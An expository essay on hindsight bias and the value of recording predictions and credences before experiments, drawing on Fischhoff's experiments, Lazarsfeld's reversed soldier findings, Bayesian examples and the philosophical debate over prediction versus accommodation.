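# Writing down predictions before experiments so that surprise can register

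## Hindsight bias, surprise and the written prediction

An advance prediction is a statement of what an experiment will show, recorded before its author knows the result. Researchers write these predictions down because people who already know a result are bad at recalling what they expected.

Suppose a researcher believes that one small part of a trained neural network does all of the network's addition. She switches that part off, expecting the network to get sums wrong, but its accuracy barely drops. She then remembers that large networks often do the same job in several places, so one part can cover for another. Within minutes, she thinks any competent person would have expected the result, though she would have found a collapse in accuracy obvious too. If a colleague had asked her that morning, she would have put the chance of this result at about one in five. Nobody asked, so she has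 no written estimate, and the one in her head has already changed.

### The terms

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overstate how predictable it was, or how strongly they expected it. The review *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) gives the example of a voter who thinks in August 2008 that Barack Obama has about a 60% chance of becoming president. After Obama wins in November, the same voter concludes that the chance in August was at least 80%.

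Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three levels, each building on the one before. The first is memory distortion ("I said it would happen"), in which the researcher misremembers her own estimate. The second is inevitability ("it had to happen"), the belief that, given how networks work, no other result was possible. The third is foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"), the belief that she herself saw the result coming. A dated note reading "20%" contradicts the false memory and makes it hard for her to keep claiming foresight, but she can still believe that the result had to happen and that she merely failed to see it.

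Hindsight bias is easy to confuse with ordinary learning, because experiments are meant to change people's minds. Roese and Vohs distinguish the two by the time to which a person applies the new knowledge. The researcher is right to believe from now on that networks have spare capacity, and to plan her next experiment accordingly, but she is wrong to think she already believed it this morning.

A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim, from 0 to 100%. The researcher's credence was about 20% that accuracy would hold and about 80% that it would fall. Most people have expectations that they have never turned into numbers. "I thought it might happen" fits nearly any number, which is part of why a vague expectation is easy to revise afterwards without noticing.

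Someone is well calibrated if her credences match how often the claims come true, so that claims she gives 80% come true about 80% of the time. Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together. If the researcher gave a result 20% and it happened, that is hardly evidence that her 20% was wrong, since such results happen one time in five even for a perfectly calibrated person. If results she gave 20% kept happening half the time, she would have good reason to distrust her picture of how networks work, but she could only discover this by counting them, which requires a record of the credences she gave beforehand.

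In the sense that matters for testing ideas, a result is surprising if the person had given it a low probability. The feeling of surprise is an unreliable sign of this. A researcher may feel no surprise because she had formed no definite expectation, although she would have called the result unlikely if asked. Or she may feel surprised only until she thinks of an explanation. Roese and Vohs report that surprising outcomes can even strengthen hindsight bias if people find a coherent explanation that resolves the surprise. A researcher who is good at thinking up mechanisms is therefore poorly placed to rely on her feelings. A result can also startle her even though she had thought it about as likely as not.

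Almost any result is improbable if it is described in enough detail. The chance that accuracy would come out at exactly 91.37% was tiny, but nobody should revise a theory over it. The relevant probability is that of an outcome someone picked out beforehand, such as "accuracy falls by more than half". The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff illustrates this in *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* (1982) with a remark by Persi Diaconis about B.D., who performed apparent feats of extrasensory perception. B.D. owed much of his success to never announcing in advance which result would count as surprising, because some coincidence or other is far more likely than a particular one.

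### Lazarsfeld's list

The best-known demonstration of how easily a finding comes to seem obvious predates research on hindsight bias. During the Second World War, the Research Branch of the US War Department studied the attitudes of more than half a million soldiers, according to the Social Science Research Council's 1949 announcement of the first two volumes of results, *The American Soldier*. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. dismissed the work as "ponderous demonstrations" of common sense. *The Statistical Soldier* (1949), a hostile notice in the magazine *Partisan Review*, deplored the social sciences' "remorseless jargon" and taste for research by committee.

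The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld (1949) wrote a guide to the two volumes of *The American Soldier* for the journal *Public Opinion Quarterly*. He listed several findings of the kind that critics had in mind, but each was "the direct opposite of what actually was found". One was that better-educated men showed more psychoneurotic symptoms than less-educated men, which makes sense if intellectuals are less ready for the stress of battle than the street-smart. Another was that Southerners stood the heat of the South Sea Islands better than Northerners, as one would expect of people used to hot weather. Lazarsfeld asked why anyone should spend so much money and energy establishing such obvious things, and only then revealed that he had reversed the findings.

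Grogan-Kaylor's *Everything Is Obvious Once You Know The Answer* reprints part of the list in Lazarsfeld's words, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Hindsight Devalues Science* (2007), on the site Read the Sequences, includes further items. Together, the two sources contain six claims.

| Claim on the list | Ready explanation | What the surveys had found |
|---|---|---|
| Better-educated soldiers had more psychoneurotic symptoms | Intellectuals are less prepared for battle | Poorly educated soldiers had more |
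| Soldiers from the country were in better spirits than soldiers from cities | Country men are used to hard labor and harsh living | City men adjusted better |
| Southerners stood the tropical climate better than Northerners | Southerners are used to heat | Southerners did no better |
| White privates were keener on promotion than Black privates | Years of oppression had worn down ambition | Black privates were keener |
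| Southern Black soldiers preferred Southern to Northern white officers | Southern officers had more experience with Black soldiers | They preferred Northern officers |
| Soldiers were more eager to go home during the fighting than after it | They were in mortal danger | They were more eager afterwards |

A reader who found the middle column plausible has explained six findings that are false. Most readers can explain the true findings just as easily. They might say that educated men have more practice at coping with new situations, and that city men are used to crowds and to taking orders from strangers. If a person can explain a result and its reverse equally well, her explanation is no evidence that she would have predicted either. The teaching page *Obvious Theories* quotes Lazarsfeld's own comment that there is "something wrong with the whole argument" from obviousness.

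Lazarsfeld's list is a teaching device, and it proves less than some retellings imply. He chose a few items from two very large volumes, presumably because their reversals sounded plausible, so the list is not evidence of how often common sense is wrong about soldiers. Nor did anyone record what readers would have guessed before they saw the claims. "Direct opposite" is also a little strong for the item on climate, where the two groups simply did not differ in the way claimed. The list still works for teaching, because it only has to show that a convincing explanation is easy to produce once the result has been announced. The sociologist Duncan Watts used the item on country soldiers for the same purpose in a 2011 book, and Scientific American's *The Anti-Predictor* aptly calls the list a "pedagogical hoax".

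### Fischhoff on what hindsight hides

Lazarsfeld was defending social science against people who thought it a waste of money. Fischhoff, who had measured hindsight bias in experiments in the mid-1970s, was more worried about how the bias affects the person who has it. His essay is about studying the past in general, from wars to stock prices, and it describes "creeping determinism", the tendency to see whatever happened as more or less bound to happen. This is pleasant in the short run, since people like to think they would have known all along, but it does harm later. Fischhoff argues that whenever people try to understand a past event, they are also testing the rules they use to interpret and anticipate the world. If they underestimate how surprising the event was, they put those rules through "inordinately weak tests" and find little reason to change them.

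Some arithmetic on the researcher's case, with invented numbers, shows how weak such a test can get. Before the experiment she gives 80% to the idea that the part does all the addition and 20% to the rival idea that the network spreads the work around. If the first idea is true, she thinks, there is only a 10% chance that accuracy will hold when she switches the part off. If the rival is true, the chance is 70%. Her overall credence that accuracy will hold is therefore

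0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22,

the one in five of the opening example. Accuracy holds. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, her credence in the first idea should now be

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.14) ≈ 36%.

A favorite theory has gone from probable to doubtful in one afternoon. Now let hindsight do its work. She tells herself that even if the part normally does all the addition, some backup was always to be expected, so that her theory had given this result a 60% chance. The same formula then yields

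0.48 / (0.48 + 0.14) ≈ 77%.

Her confidence has slipped from 80% to 77%, and she carries on as before. The whole loss comes from one misremembered number, not from falsified data or a mistake in the calculation.

Fischhoff explains why the number shifts despite good intentions. When people learn an outcome, they immediately make sense of it by fitting it into what they already know about the subject, so it looks like a natural product of the situation as they now understand it. This happens so smoothly that they may not notice the news has affected them, and when they try to reconstruct their earlier state of mind, they start from their current one. He adds that simply warning them of the danger has little effect.

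Fischhoff suggested trying to convince oneself that events could have turned out differently. He thought this was probably not enough, so he also suggested looking for the original uncertainty in records made before the outcome. He asked whether there were transcripts of the information that reached the Pearl Harbor command before 7 a.m. on December 7, diaries that captured Chamberlain's view of Hitler in 1939, or a notebook listing the stocks an investor considered before choosing one. He also mentioned Douglas Freeman, the biographer of Robert E. Lee, who tried not to know about later events while he worked on any given period. Fischhoff admired the method but doubted that Freeman could have been unaware that Lee surrendered at Appomattox.

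### Yudkowsky's rule

People happened to leave all of these records behind. Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, argued for making such records on purpose in a pair of blog posts in August 2007. One of them, *Hindsight Bias* (Yudkowsky, 2007), quotes Fischhoff's passage on weak tests and argues that the test of a model (by which he means any set of beliefs that yields expectations) is how much probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Hindsight bias makes people think their model gave that outcome much more probability than it did, and telling them to guard against the bias does not help. He therefore concludes, "You have to write down your predictions in advance."

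The companion post, *Hindsight Devalues Science*, uses Lazarsfeld's list, which reached Yudkowsky through a 1994 social psychology textbook. He presents five of the claims as established facts and asks how many the reader could have predicted, and whether there were any "where your model takes a hit". He then reveals that the actual findings were the opposite, but adds that he may have reversed the results a second time, and asks whether thinking about the claims feels different now that the reader really does not know. This addition is clever because it briefly puts the reader back in the position of having to predict.

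Yudkowsky argues that hindsight bias leads people to undervalue researchers' work, especially in the fields they understand best, because there they can most easily fit a new finding into what they already believe. He thinks it is worse that they also fail to notice evidence against their own views. "We need to make a conscious effort to be shocked enough," he writes. This asks for a change in attitude, which Fischhoff's account of the bias suggests would not achieve much. The rule in the first post is more practical, since a number on paper stays the same whatever its author feels later.

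One commenter on the first post agreed that writing forecasts down was the obvious solution, but argued that the benefit is largest where hindsight bias is largest, and those cases are hard to identify in advance. People who recommend the practice may be thinking of striking cases picked out after the fact, and so may overrate it because of the same bias they want to cure. The commenter asked how anyone could get an unbiased estimate of the practice's value, and Yudkowsky's posts do not provide one.

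Researchers now record predictions in several ways. The simplest is a prediction log, a dated list of predictions with credences. Its owner later adds the outcomes and can grade the predictions with a scoring formula. In preregistration, researchers deposit a public, time-stamped record of their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. In a forecast survey, other people, usually experts in the field, predict what a study will find before its results are out. Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated result occurs, so the price can serve as a probability.

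## How knowing a result changes what people think they expected

### The war in Nepal

Fischhoff's first experiments on hindsight used events that his participants knew almost nothing about. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975; 2003 reprint), he gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but the mountains suited their raiding tactics and the British had trouble finding them. The passage stopped before the end of the war, and the students then assigned probabilities adding up to 100% to four possible outcomes.

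One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying that one of the four outcomes had really happened, with a different outcome for each group. The British won, so three of these groups read something false. If students in those three groups gave the false outcome a higher probability, they cannot have done so by correctly working out how the war must have ended. The averages below come from 100 English-speaking students, 20 in each group.

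| Outcome | Average probability from students told no outcome | Average probability from students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran the same design with a second class on the Gurkha passage, and with passages on a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and on two psychotherapy patients. In all 24 of his comparisons, the students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher average probability than the students who had not. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points, and the largest was 23.4 points, for a British victory. Only 2.1% of the students who had read that an outcome happened rated it as certain, at 100%.

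The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much each statement in the passage had mattered to the outcome. In the Hebrew-speaking class, students who believed the British had won gave an average rating of 5.78 to the statement that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. The outcome therefore changed which facts looked important as well as how likely the ending seemed, so a student who believed the British had won could point to a sentence in the passage as an apparent sign of that victory.

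Giving an outcome a higher probability after it happens can be correct. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) gives the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each color, so the chance that the fifth will be blue is 50%. If the fifth is blue, she should then think blue a little more likely than before. If every mix seemed equally likely at the start, the chance of blue on the next draw is now 4/7, or about 57%. She would be wrong only if she claimed that her estimate was already 57% before the fifth draw.

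The students who knew how the war ended might have been learning in this legitimate way, so Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened. If they could set the outcome aside, their answers should match those of students who never heard it. But in 13 of 16 comparisons, they gave the stated outcome a higher average probability than uninformed students had. The average difference was 9.2 points, not significantly different from the original 10.8.

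The often-retold Gurkha passage gave weak results in this follow-up. Students who were told of a British victory and tried to ignore it gave that outcome a 29.8% probability, against 29.4% for uninformed students. For two of the other three outcomes, students told the result gave slightly lower estimates than uninformed students. Only the estimate for a stalemate with a peace settlement rose clearly, from 12.4% to 21.2%. Fischhoff could find no explanation except sampling error, and he may well have been right, since each group had fewer than 25 students. Still, most of the evidence that people cannot ignore an outcome came from the passages about the riot and the two patients.

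### Nixon's trips to Peking and Moscow

None of these students had made a prediction before learning the outcome, so the experiments could not show how people remember predictions they actually made. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth tested this in 1972, when President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union. They asked students at two Israeli universities to estimate the probabilities of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the two superpowers agreeing on a joint space program. They did not tell the students that there would be a follow-up.

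Between two weeks and several months after a trip, the students filled in the questionnaire again. Fischhoff and Beyth asked them to give the same probabilities as before or, if they had forgotten, the probabilities they would have given at the time. The students then marked which events they believed had happened. About three-quarters of them tended to remember higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had happened. 84% of students showed this distortion when three to six months separated the two questionnaires, and 67% when only two weeks did.

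Forgetting also pulls remembered numbers away from the extremes, but it should do so whether or not the event happened. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted one line to the typical answers for events students believed had happened and another for events they believed had not. For an event a student had originally given 20%, the lines predict that she would remember giving it about 61% if she believed it had happened and about 20% if she believed it had not. Some points behind these lines rest on five or fewer answers, so the exact figures are shaky, but the gap is far too wide for forgetting alone to explain.

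The students' original forecasts were quite well calibrated except for unlikely events. They believed that 10% of the events they had given no chance had happened, and 16% of those they had given 5%. In their remembered forecasts, most of these surprises had disappeared, and very few events below 30% seemed to have happened. Fischhoff and Beyth describe a forecaster who gave an event 30%, saw it happen and remembers having given it 50%. She decides to be ready next time for anything with a 50% chance, so the next event she gives 30% will surprise her again.

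Some students had missed the first session, so at the second they estimated the probabilities they would have given before the trip. Fischhoff and Beyth compared these estimates with the typical forecasts of the students who had attended, and found roughly the same bias. This comparison is rougher, because nobody knows what the absent students would have said, but it offers little evidence that making an explicit prediction protects a person's memory of it. A written prediction helps memory only if its author rereads it, and the students who had written down fifteen or thirty numbers in the first session could not do so because the experimenters kept the sheets.

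### Judging the results of experiments

Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises*, discussed the complaint, which Lazarsfeld had answered earlier, that a study told people only what they could have predicted. They observed that laypeople judge whether research is informative by whether they learned anything new or were surprised by the results. If knowing a result reduces surprise, this test will make research look less informative than it was.

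*Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) summarizes experiments in which all the participants read how a study had been set up. The hindsight group also read the actual result, while the foresight group considered the possible results hypothetically. The hindsight group found the actual results less surprising and thought them more likely to replicate, or come out the same if someone repeated the study. This matters in practice because a researcher who thinks a result was almost inevitable has little reason to repeat the experiment.

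Slovic and Fischhoff then asked people who knew the result to explain how the study could have produced the opposite one. This reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. In the original experiment, the foresight group had considered two opposite results, while the hindsight group had considered only the real one. Munnich and colleagues point out that the difference between the groups was smaller when both had considered two results than when both had considered only one. So the size of the bias depends partly on whether people are led to consider the result that did not occur.

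Chen, Kwan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and Prospective Hindsight Bias*, repeated the original experiment with 608 people and again found the bias. They did not repeat the part about explaining the opposite result. FORRT's *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises*, a page in an online atlas of replications, gives the average effect as d = 0.40, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If answers follow a bell curve, this means that about 66% of the people who knew the result leaned further toward it than the average person who did not. Alexander Davis also ran the original experiment online for his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, but the public record of his data, *The Psychology of Experimental Surprises*, describes only the survey, so it doesn't show whether he found the bias.

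Munnich and colleagues expected to find hindsight bias but mostly did not. They ran the same experiment with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students, using four published findings on topics such as television and language delay in small children, and whether students should change their answers on tests. One group explained why the actual result might occur, without knowing it was the actual result. A second group read the result and explained it, and a third read both the result and a ready-made explanation.

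Among the online workers, those who did not know the results gave the highest surprise ratings for all four findings, but the difference was statistically reliable for only one. The groups of workers did not differ reliably in how likely they thought the findings were to replicate. Among the students, surprise did not differ reliably for any finding, but those who knew the result about test answers were reliably more confident that it would replicate than those who did not.

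These results are weak evidence for hindsight bias, but the design made the bias hard to detect. Before rating surprise and replication, every participant had to explain how a different result could have come about, which is the remedy Slovic and Fischhoff had tried. The participants who did not know the result had also just argued for it. Munnich and colleagues suggest that explaining an alternative may have removed the bias. Testing this would require a group that considers only one result, which they named as their next step.

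### How dependable the effect is

Yudkowsky's *Hindsight Bias* credits the Gurkha experiment to Fischhoff and Beyth and says that people who know an answer "vastly overestimate" how predictable it was. "Vastly" is too strong for an average shift of around ten percentage points, although the shifts in memory after Nixon's trips were sometimes much larger.

Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's follow-up, in which people tried to ignore the outcome, have given mixed results. Chen and colleagues succeeded with 890 people. FORRT's *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* gives their average effect as d = 0.60 and also lists two failed replications. In one, *A Preregistered Replication Study of Fischhoff (1975)*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found no reliable difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not. The effect pooled across all their comparisons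 was only 0.12. Pinto (2024) reported the other. Both failed studies also asked about depressive symptoms, so they may not be independent.

By the same conversion as before, 0.60 means that about 73% of informed people exceed the average of the uninformed, and 0.12 means that about 55% do, close to the 50% expected if there were no effect. The gap is too large to dismiss. The passages may explain some of it, since even Fischhoff's students were hardly affected by the Gurkha war when they tried to ignore its outcome.

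Hindsight bias may also depend on who is tested. In *Hindsight Bias Around the World*, Pohl, Bender and Lachmann (2002) tested 225 internet users from four continents and found a large bias of similar size in every sample except the German and Dutch ones, which showed none. The researchers thought that peculiarities of the questions and of those participants might explain the exception.

Researchers' expertise in what they study may not protect them from hindsight bias. It could if experts made better forecasts than other people or remembered their forecasts better. Roese and Vohs report that an early meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, linked expertise with less hindsight bias. Guilbault and colleagues found no such link in 2004, even though they had more studies and a stricter definition of expertise.

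### When the surprise survives

People sometimes remember that a result surprised them. After Nixon's trips, only 57% of the students, not reliably more than half, tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they actually had to events that did not happen. In one class, 60% remembered giving higher ones. Fischhoff and Beyth noted that the trips had produced less than many observers expected, so the students may have remembered being surprised by what failed to happen.

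The evidence on very surprising outcomes is mixed. In his 1975 experiments, Fischhoff found that the less likely an outcome had seemed to uninformed students, the more its estimated odds rose among students told it had happened. But he calculated the rise by comparing the two groups' estimates, then checked it against the same uninformed estimates. If a small uninformed group happened to estimate an outcome's odds too low, the outcome would look both unlikely and strongly affected, which would create part of the pattern by chance. Pohl, Bender and Lachmann found the reverse. They asked 35 people in China and 20 in Germany to rate how surprising the study's items were, and only the less surprising items had produced hindsight bias.

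Some psychologists argue that a big enough surprise reverses hindsight bias, so that people afterwards give the outcome a lower probability than they would have given it beforehand. Mazursky and Ofir reported this in 1990 in *"I Could Never Have Expected It to Happen"*, and again for very surprising outcomes in 1997. Mark and Mellor objected in 1994 to what they called a "purported reversal". Other researchers asked whether cues about the answer the experimenter wanted could make the bias appear to reverse.

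Someone who says "I could never have expected it" may remember correctly that she gave the outcome a 3% chance, in which case she isn't biased. Or she may have given it 30% and now be exaggerating how unthinkable it seemed. She can't tell which is true from how surprised she feels, but she can check if she wrote down her credence beforehand.

People also have motives for claiming more or less foresight than they had. Several studies in Roese and Vohs's review found less hindsight bias after bad outcomes, and others found more. Roese and Vohs suggest that the difference may depend on whether people had control over what happened. Someone whose own project fails can escape blame by saying nobody could have seen it coming, while a bystander gains by saying she knew it would fail. By the same reasoning, a researcher whose experiment fails may exaggerate her surprise, and a colleague who reads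 about it may exaggerate his foresight. Hindsight therefore doesn't always erase surprise, and a written prediction helps guard against errors in either direction.

### Warnings and alternatives

As Fischhoff said, warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. In experiments, neither urging participants to judge more carefully nor explaining the bias and how to avoid it made an appreciable difference. This is not very surprising, because people who know that their memory has shifted still don't know what they originally expected.

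Asking people how things could have turned out differently works better. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which physicians read about a patient's symptoms and then learned the correct diagnosis. Some of the physicians also had to give one reason why each candidate diagnosis might have been right. They showed less hindsight bias than physicians who weren't asked for reasons, though they still showed some.

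Asking people for too many alternatives makes hindsight bias worse. Sanna and colleagues asked people for either two or ten thoughts about how the Gurkha war might have ended differently. Those who gave two considered the alternative ending more likely, while those who gave ten considered it less likely. Ten thoughts are hard to come up with, and people apparently take the difficulty as a sign that the alternative was implausible. The effect disappeared when experimenters encouraged participants to blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend two or three alternatives at most.

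Roese and Vohs warn that thinking about what might have been can increase hindsight bias if it picks out one satisfying cause. An athlete who loses a match may think that she would have won if she had trained harder. This explanation makes the loss seem inevitable given how she trained. Similarly, a researcher who says that her method would have worked with more data has imagined a different result, but has also made the real one look more inevitable.

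### What a written record can correct

Roese and Vohs distinguish three errors with different causes: misremembering one's own estimate, thinking that the result had to happen, and thinking that one saw it coming. They trace the false memory mainly to failures of recall and to the way new knowledge merges with old. They attribute the sense that the result was inevitable mainly to having a good causal story. They think the belief in one's own foresight depends more on how easily the explanation comes to mind and on the wish to think well of oneself. A 2010 experiment by Nestler and colleagues supports the distinction, but Roese and Vohs call the evidence sparse.

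A written credence fully corrects the false memory, provided that the researcher looks at it. She should write it early, because her memory can shift even before she knows the result. Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur found in 2023 that people's memories of their own estimates shifted when they learned the true values of other objects in the same domain, according to *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a replication of their work. People's estimates for new objects also improved, so the distortion accompanied real learning. A researcher who reads three related papers while her experiment runs may therefore learn more about the subject but lose track of what she originally expected.

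The record also limits false claims of foresight, but only for the questions it covers. If the researcher predicted how far accuracy would fall, and the striking result is a change in the kind of errors the network makes, she can still believe she expected it. She can also discount the number she wrote down, saying that she put 20% to be cautious but had a strong feeling about it.

A written prediction does little to correct the belief that the result had to happen, because the researcher can admit she was uncertain and still think that facts she had overlooked determined the outcome. Sometimes she will be right. To find out, she has to consider how the same facts could have led to another result, as the physicians did with their rival diagnoses.

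A researcher also can't learn what other people expected from her own written predictions. Fischhoff gave the passages to another 94 students and asked them to guess how students who did not know the outcome had answered. Students who knew an outcome guessed probabilities for it that were 8.7 points higher, on average, than the guesses of students who did not know it. A reviewer who calls a finding obvious is making the same kind of guess about what other people expected, and the only good way to check it is to ask those people before the result is out.

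## Whether it matters that a prediction came first

The argument for writing predictions down has three premises. A result supports a theory to the extent that the theory gave it a higher probability than rival theories did. People who know the result overstate the probability their own theory gave it. A dated record keeps the original number. Together these premises support the rule Yudkowsky proposed, though his version left out rival theories. Rival theories matter because a theory that gave a result a probability of only 20% still gains support from it if every other theory gave it 5%.

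The first premise comes from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use here in terms of odds:

odds on the theory afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the result if the theory is true ÷ probability of the result if the rival is true).

Hindsight almost canceled an update in the earlier example of the switched-off network part, but it can also reverse one. Suppose a researcher thinks her theory and its one rival are equally likely. She judges that a certain result has a 20% chance if her theory is true and a 60% chance if the rival is true. The result occurs, so the odds are now 20 to 60, or 1 to 3, and her credence in her theory should fall from 50% to 25%. But she remembers having given the result a 70% chance if her theory is true. With that number the odds are 70 to 60, and her credence rises to about 54%.

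If she remembers her number as higher than the rival's 60%, she will update toward her theory instead of away from it. Hindsight may inflate the rival's number too. If 20% became 30% and 60% became 90%, the ratio would still be 1 to 3 and her update would not change. Her update is biased toward her own theory if hindsight raises its number by a larger proportion than the rival's. The experiments on the Gurkha war and Nixon's trips did not test for this, because the students estimated how likely an outcome was overall, not how likely it was under each theory. People probably favor their own theory, because they know it best and can explain the most with it, but the second premise goes a little beyond the evidence for hindsight bias.

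The third premise also needs care, because an ordinary log entry may record the wrong number. The researcher's overall credence in the result was 40%, halfway between 20% and 60%. If she writes down only "40%", she can later persuade herself that the result had a 70% chance under her theory and a 10% chance under the rival. Those numbers also average 40%, so they are consistent with the entry, but they raise her credence in her theory to 87.5%. She needs to write down separately what she expects if her theory is true and what she expects if the rival is true.

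### No date in the formula

A critic can accept this arithmetic and point out that Bayes' rule takes no account of when a prediction was made. If a theory makes a result 20% likely, it does so whether someone worked that out before or after the experiment.

Philosophers have argued about this for almost two centuries. A theory predicts a result if nobody used the result to build the theory, and accommodates it if someone built the theory to fit. Older writers considered only whether the result was already known. Predictivism is the view that predicted results support a theory more strongly than accommodated ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes the dispute between William Whewell, who thought that a theory could not predict something surprising by luck, and John Stuart Mill, who thought that such successes were "well calculated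 to impress the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes sided with Mill in 1921 and explained why prediction seems special. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason to believe it, whereas someone who proposes it afterwards may have no reason except the fit. The first hypothesis is better supported because of that other reason, not because of the timing.

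The philosopher Colin Howson made a similar point with probabilities. Suppose that two theories start out at 50% each. One implies the result. The other has an adjustable parameter with ten equally likely values, and implies the result at only one of them. The second theory therefore gave the result a 10% chance, and once the result is in, its probability should drop to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. Its supporters may instead choose the value that works and say that their theory now implies the result too. If they also let the adjusted theory keep the full 50%, they will conclude that the two theories are still equally probable. This is a mistake, because the version with that value started at only 5%.

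People can do this calculation correctly without knowing when the prediction was made. But the supporters do need to remember that the dial had nine other settings, which is easy to forget once they have found the one that works. So the critic is right about the formula, but memory is an unreliable source for the numbers that go into it.

Some predictivists have gone much further and claimed that a result never supports a theory that someone built to fit it. Ronald Giere argued in 1984 that such a result had no chance of refuting the theory, so the fit proves nothing. In Howson's counterexample, someone draws many tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and concludes that the fraction of black tickets in the urn is about the same as in her draws. She built this hypothesis entirely from the data, and the data support it very well. In Deborah Mayo's example, a teacher adds up her students'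 test scores, divides by the number of students and announces the class average. Her method guarantees a number that fits the scores, but it would not have produced that number if the true average were different. These examples refute the extreme claim, but not the milder view that prediction is often a sign of something else that matters, such as a good method or a theory that nobody has distorted to fit the data.

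### Mendeleev's gaps

The favorite historical example is the periodic table. In his table of 1871, Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the 62 known elements mainly by atomic weight, noticed that their properties recurred, and predicted that undiscovered elements would fill the gaps in the pattern. Chemists later found three of them: gallium in the mid-1870s, scandium in 1879 and germanium in 1886. According to Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, chemists were skeptical at first but confidently expected the third element once the first two were found. He argued that two more elements hardly added to the evidence from the first 62, so chemists must have been impressed that those two had been predicted.

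Maher used an imaginary experiment to explain why they would have been right. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, reports the results and predicts that the 100th toss will be heads. Another person writes down 100 results in advance, also with heads for the 100th, and the first 99 tosses all match her list. Most people would put the probability of heads on the 100th toss at about 50% in the first case and nearly 100% in the second. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1 in 630 billion billion billion. Even someone who had thought there was only a one-in-a-billion chance that the second person could foresee coin tosses should now be almost certain that she can.

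This answers the critic's objection within Bayes' rule. The rule requires people to use all their evidence, which can include the fact that someone made a prediction beforehand, because that fact bears on whether her method is reliable. Maher proved that prediction adds support under certain assumptions, and he acknowledged that it adds nothing if people are already sure that the method works or already sure that it is no better than guessing. Marc Lange found another exception. If the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads, people trust the person who watched them about as much as the person who predicted them, since anyone can see the pattern. On Lange's account, a successful prediction matters in Maher's case because it suggests a hidden connection between tosses that look random.

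Maher's historical evidence has held up less well than his mathematics. His main evidence that chemists' attitudes changed was that the Royal Society gave Mendeleev its Davy Medal in 1882, after two of the discoveries. Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, checked the citation. The Society awarded the medal jointly to Mendeleev and Lothar Meyer, who had a very similar table but had not predicted any new elements. It praised the "marvellous regularity" among elements already known and did not mention the new ones. Scerri and Worrall also note that the chemist who discovered gallium had not heard of Mendeleev's prediction and could just as well have discovered it six years earlier, before the table existed. They find it "frankly bizarre" to suppose that gallium would have supported the table much less if he had.

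The lack of any mention of Mendeleev's predictions in a medal citation doesn't prove that chemists ignored them. William Crookes wrote in 1877 that chemists should await the element now called germanium with "anxious interest" because it would shed light on the theory. The historian Stephen Brush had looked for cases in which scientists gave predictions extra weight, and he thought Mendeleev's was the first he had found.

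A more damaging point is that several of Mendeleev's many predictions were wrong. One list of nine later predictions contains five successes and four failures. He calculated an atomic weight of 0.17 for "newtonium", which he took to be the material of the ether thought to carry light, but no such element exists. He expected gallium's melting point to fall between those of aluminum and indium, but it melts at 30°C, far below either. Five out of nine is still impressive for undiscovered elements, but it would not justify the confidence that Maher attributed to the chemists. Maher's argument depends on how reliable Mendeleev's method is, which nobody can estimate from the successes alone. Popular accounts of Mendeleev mention three elements and leave out newtonium. A complete list of his predictions and their outcomes would have corrected that omission.

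### Fudging and overfitting

Peter Lipton gave a different reason to prefer predictions. A scientist who needs her theory to fit an awkward fact may force it to fit. Chemists once thought that burning substances gave off a material called phlogiston. When they found that some substances gained weight as they burned, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. A scientist can't fudge her theory to fit a result she doesn't yet have. Lipton's critics reply that other scientists can examine the theory and see whether it is contrived, so they don't need to know whether the prediction came first. Scerri and Worrall think experts could settle any such suspicion. Lipton was less optimistic, especially about the theory's author, who may sincerely find her adjustment natural.

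Researchers who fit curves to data can make this worry precise. Real measurements contain random errors, so a curve that passes through every point has partly captured the errors and will tend to do badly on new data. Statisticians call this overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when scientists fail to guard against it. They rely on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who showed how to estimate a model's accuracy on new data:

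score = log(probability of the data under the model's best-fitting curve) − number of adjustable parameters.

Say that a straight line, with two parameters, has a log probability of −50, and a wiggly curve with eight parameters fits better, at −47. Their scores are −52 and −55, so the straight line should predict better despite its worse fit. (The numbers are invented.)

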